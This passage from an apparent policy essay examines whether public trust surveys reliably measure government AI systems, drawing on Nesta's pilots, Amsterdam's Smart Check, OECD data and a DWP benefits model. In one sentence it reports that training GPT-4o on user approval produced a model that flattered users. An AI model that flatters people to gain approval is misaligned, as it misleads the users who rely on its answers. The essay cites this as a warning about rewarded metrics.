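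Trust can change with a system's quality only if people find out about that quality, so it is not a reliable measure of quality for systems that few people know about. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, trust differed greatly between good and bad systems because the researchers described the systems to participants. In Australia, the Medicare breach could not have affected survey answers during the 97 days before it became public. Trust can also rise when no system has changed. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes discussions about a government tool in which the share of participants who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. The participants may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but the public sector did not change during the discussions.

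General questions do not separate trust in AI well from other opinions. Answers to the OECD's six items are closely related to each other and are also linked to expectations about emissions, which suggests that people are partly rating their government. Party politics also influences answers. In the Ada–Turing survey, right-wing respondents saw more net benefit in AI welfare assessment than left-wing respondents did. Views about jobs are harder to separate because a deployment can cause people to lose their jobs. In Nesta's discussions of a time-saving tool, some participants asked whether it would make staff redundant. A fall in trust for that reason would be relevant to the decision to deploy the tool, but would not show that the tool had become less accurate.

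The failure is only partial, because people do distinguish between topics. On average, 52% thought public bodies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, while 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect it from unauthorised access or misuse. The questions describe different risks, so AI may not explain the whole 20-point gap. A survey could reduce the influence of general opinions by also asking about trust in the department's staff and reporting the difference between trust in the model and trust in the staff.

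Canada's figures do not fit well with the idea that trust predicts use. The country ranks 42nd out of 47 for trust in AI but 15th in the world for individual use, at 37%, although the two rankings cover different sets of countries. Among firms that had not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The Government of Canada accepts that this is "not resistance", yet elsewhere in the strategy it describes low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints". More trust would do little to increase adoption among firms that see no use for AI.

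NORC's survey of Americans showed that individuals who trust AI more also tend to use it more, but a single survey cannot show whether trust or use came first. The evidence from McGrath and colleagues concerns what people intend to do. For a claimant, the relevant behaviour is different and includes applying, appealing and giving up a claim. To test whether trust predicts this behaviour, the department would have to link people's trust scores to what they did in the following year. On the evidence so far, a population's trust figure does not reliably predict behaviour.

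High trust may not even predict continued high trust. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, built a mathematical model in which trust and public controversy affect each other. A simplified version with one person shows the main idea. Let t be how far the person's trust is above or below its usual level, and let c be the same for controversy. With invented numbers, their values in the next period are

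next t = 0.5t − 0.3c

next c = 0.2t + mc

Here m combines people's memory of past controversies with the tendency of one controversy to start another. The effects of a scandal shrink by about 40% per period if m is 0.6, but eventually grow by about 10% per period if m is 1.2. The usual level of trust appears in neither equation, so a population with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. Lai and colleagues add that stability is not evidence of fairness, since people may have settled views of an unfair system. They have no survey data, and they assume as a modelling choice that higher trust makes controversy more intense. But the model shows why a government shouldn't read a high score as protection against the next scandal.

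The evidence on whether trust figures stay reliable when people are rewarded for raising them is indirect, because neither Britain nor Canada has a trust target that officials could game. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a warning, since training on users' approval contributed to a model that flattered them. Findings that began as independent research also face commercial pressure. A Social Enterprise UK update about Magic Notes, which is made by the company Beam, reports that the consultation involved 137 people and that 83% of participants were positive. The 83% applies only to the general public in the study. Among the 36 care recipients, 75% were positive, so the figure for everyone was about 81%. The error is small, but it favours the product and hides the lower figure among the people whose meetings the software records. Until someone shows otherwise, trust figures should be presumed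 to become unreliable when people are rewarded for raising them.

### Reporting trust beside performance

Publishing trust and performance figures together would reveal some of these failures. For the benefits model, the performance figures could include the share of reviews that find an error and the number of people with correct claims who are reviewed, with separate figures for disabled claimants. Someone other than the department would check these figures, and a trust survey would cover the same months. Readers could then see whether trust and performance moved in the same direction.

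| | Performance improves | Performance gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | The rise may be warranted | People may be unaware of the decline, or something else is raising trust |
| Trust falls | People may be unaware of the improvement, or may have another complaint | The fall may be warranted |

In the two cases where trust and performance agree, trust may be warranted, but something else could have changed both. The cases where they disagree are more useful because they give the department reason to investigate what people know and what the performance figures leave out.

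Outsiders can compare polls about San Francisco's robotaxis with crash records, although nobody designed the two to match. Few governments could make a similar comparison for their own AI systems. According to the OECD, 10 of 36 countries measure any impact of their AI uses, 11 carry out audits after deployment, and eight have channels for feedback or complaints. At most eight could therefore publish all three types of information. Half of the countries nevertheless say they consider evidence of potential savings or efficiency when deciding whether to adopt AI.

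When a deployment has a clear purpose, evaluators can measure its outcome directly. Canada's strategy describes CHARTWatch, an AI system in a Toronto hospital that warns staff when patients are likely to deteriorate. A study found 26% fewer unexpected deaths on the ward after the hospital turned it on. Other changes at the hospital may explain part of that fall, but the fall is still much stronger evidence of whether the system works than patients' trust in it could be. A trust survey could show whether patients object to the monitoring.

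### Panels of decision subjects

Performance figures are easier to interpret alongside the views of the people affected. A panel study of claimants would show the department what they think and who has changed their mind. With 400 members and a correlation of 0.6 between waves, a change in the share who trust the model would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. With 36 members, as in Nesta's group of care recipients, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, so the panel could miss a change of ten points or more.

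Amsterdam involved a broadly similar group when it developed Smart Check, an algorithm that selected social assistance applications for further investigation, much as the DWP's model selects claims. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) reports that a citizen council on work, participation and income provided "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The site's project overview describes participation as crucial during development but notes that the team found it difficult to present the project clearly.

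People who examined the same algorithm disagreed about it. In an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, one critic saw "unfixable problems" in using it on real people, while the pilot's manager was proud of its potential to remove bias. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city listed its bias analysis as an advantage and promised to judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. City council members later held a technical session on the results of the evaluation and how to determine bias, then agreed with the responsible alderman to stop using the algorithm.

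Involving citizens therefore did not replace an evaluation, and a favourable trust score from the citizen council would not have replaced one either. The council also differed from the panel proposed here because it advised on a design and was not set up to track claimants' trust. Combining the two roles would be risky, because people who help shape a system may come to feel responsible for it. The department could recruit one group to give advice and randomly select another to answer the survey.

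### Asking people after they have learned more

A panel of claimants like Ruth would still have little to say about a model they had never heard of. Researchers can instead tell people about the system, let them discuss it, and then ask what they think. This measures what people would think if they knew more, rather than how much the population trusts the system now.

In 2024, Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected people to discuss the future of AI in the European Union and published a summary of their views. Nesta's "social readiness" process is closer to a measurement. According to Nesta's *Public AI assurance*, the process began as a proof of concept in 2025, with pilots on two tools. Researchers assess a tool against a standard set of criteria and prepare material about it, which experts review. Small groups learn about AI and its risks in general, then about the tool and the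 service it belongs to. They discuss the benefits, risks and safeguards, and each person gives their own ratings.

The first pilot involved 144 people and a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes. After the discussions, 67% thought Consult would benefit the consultation process, and 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, while 29% thought the opposite. People were less worried about Consult than they had been about AI in general, but more than 75% were still concerned that someone could manipulate the model. These results fit Peach's argument in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, based on Nesta's research, that context about a specific tool can turn fear into "more pragmatic criticism".

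Nesta reports an "11% increase" in trust that the public sector will use AI responsibly. The figure rose from 34% to 45%, which is an increase of 11 percentage points, or about a third. The same 144 people answered twice. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the rise would be about 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance, compared with 1.9 for two separate samples of that size. But there was no comparison group, and taking part in an enjoyable event, or seeing that the government had asked for their views, may have reassured people as much as anything they learned. One participant said that being asked by the government gave them "a bit of confidence".

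Nesta presents the rise in trust as a benefit of its process, and its announcement of the second pilot describes the process as a way to increase trust. This makes the process a problematic measure of trust, because a department could use the same discussions to raise trust and to report how high it was. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling some groups that independent tests had found a system accurate and others that the tests had found serious errors. They could use an invented system to avoid misleading anyone about a real one. If both sets of groups ended up trusting the system equally, their trust would reflect reassurance from the discussions rather than the test results.

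In the second pilot, 101 members of the public and 36 care recipients discussed Magic Notes in September and October 2025. The shares who were positive, 83% and 75%, differ by only about one standard error, so the pilot could easily miss a real difference of this size. It also came late. More than 100 local councils were already trialling the tool, and some participants said the assessment should have come first. A favourable result after a system has spread that widely is of little help to a council deciding whether to try it.

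News reports can also make the effect of discussion look larger than it was. Horton writes that "only 13 percent of participants were satisfied with current delivery" of social care, but that after discussion 74% thought the benefits of the tool, Magic Notes, outweighed its risks. The 13% measures satisfaction with social care, so it is not a baseline for opinion of Magic Notes. Dissatisfaction with the existing service may have made people more willing to accept the tool.

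### Trust after disclosed failures

A trust figure that never falls when people learn of a serious failure does not measure anything useful about the system. A department could test its figure by surveying people monthly, recording the date each failure became public, and comparing trust before and after. It should make the same comparison over the same dates for a similar system that had no failure, because news about AI can affect trust in both systems.

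Suppose trust in the benefits model falls from 50 to 41 after the department admits that the model wrongly selected thousands of disabled claimants for review, while trust in a similar model at the tax office falls from 50 to 47. The extra fall of 6 points should be larger among people who had heard the news, and serious failures should cause a larger extra fall than minor ones. If a spelling mistake in a letter causes the same extra fall, people are reacting to publicity rather than to the amount of harm done.

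Roy Morgan's monthly figures on Optus come close to this design, since they showed high distrust of the company soon after its network failure. The comparison with industries is useful, but the figures measure trust in a brand rather than an AI system, and the published results do not separate respondents by what they had heard. GrowSF's polls on robotaxis were too far apart for this purpose.

A fall in trust after a failure shows that the survey is working, so nobody should punish the department for the fall itself. Otherwise, managers would have a reason to hide failures. The department's performance figures should count the failure whether the department or a newspaper discovered it, and its record on disclosure should count separately.

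### Independent fieldwork and fixed questions

All of these designs depend on someone asking the same questions even when the answers are likely to be unfavourable. Nesta asks the same five questions about every tool, so the results of its two pilots are easier to compare than polls with different wording. Of the people who discussed Consult, 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 74% of the public group for Magic Notes. The gap is almost five standard errors. People evidently distinguished between the tools or the services that use them, though nobody has shown that the tool with the higher rating performs better.

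Keeping the wording the same is harder over several years. Since 2023, the OECD has asked whether people expect their government to regulate new technologies appropriately. In 2025 it changed the wording slightly, removing "digital applications" so that AI was the only example. The share who thought appropriate regulation was likely remained stable on average, at 42% in 2025, but the two versions may not measure quite the same thing. The six-outcome question was new in 2025, so it has no trend yet. If the OECD keeps its wording, a second wave will show where answers have changed by country, but still not whether any particular system has improved.

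The OECD's fieldwork has the advantage that no single agency chose the questions to suit its own software. An assessment is less independent when the maker of the tool helps to produce it. The government team behind Consult, for example, wrote that it was "delighted to have supported Nesta in developing this label". The team had to explain its tool to Nesta, and the report includes criticism and recommendations, which the team accepted. But a department that supplies the information and benefits from a good rating should not also choose the questions, the sample or the date of publication.

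For the benefits model, an outside body could commit to a published plan and release the results on a fixed date, whatever they were. The body would also need a rule for updates to the model. Nesta's label for Consult requires a new assessment if the developers make a significant change, such as removing the human check on the themes the AI finds. With a similar rule, the DWP could not use claimants' approval of one version of its model as evidence of their trust in the next.
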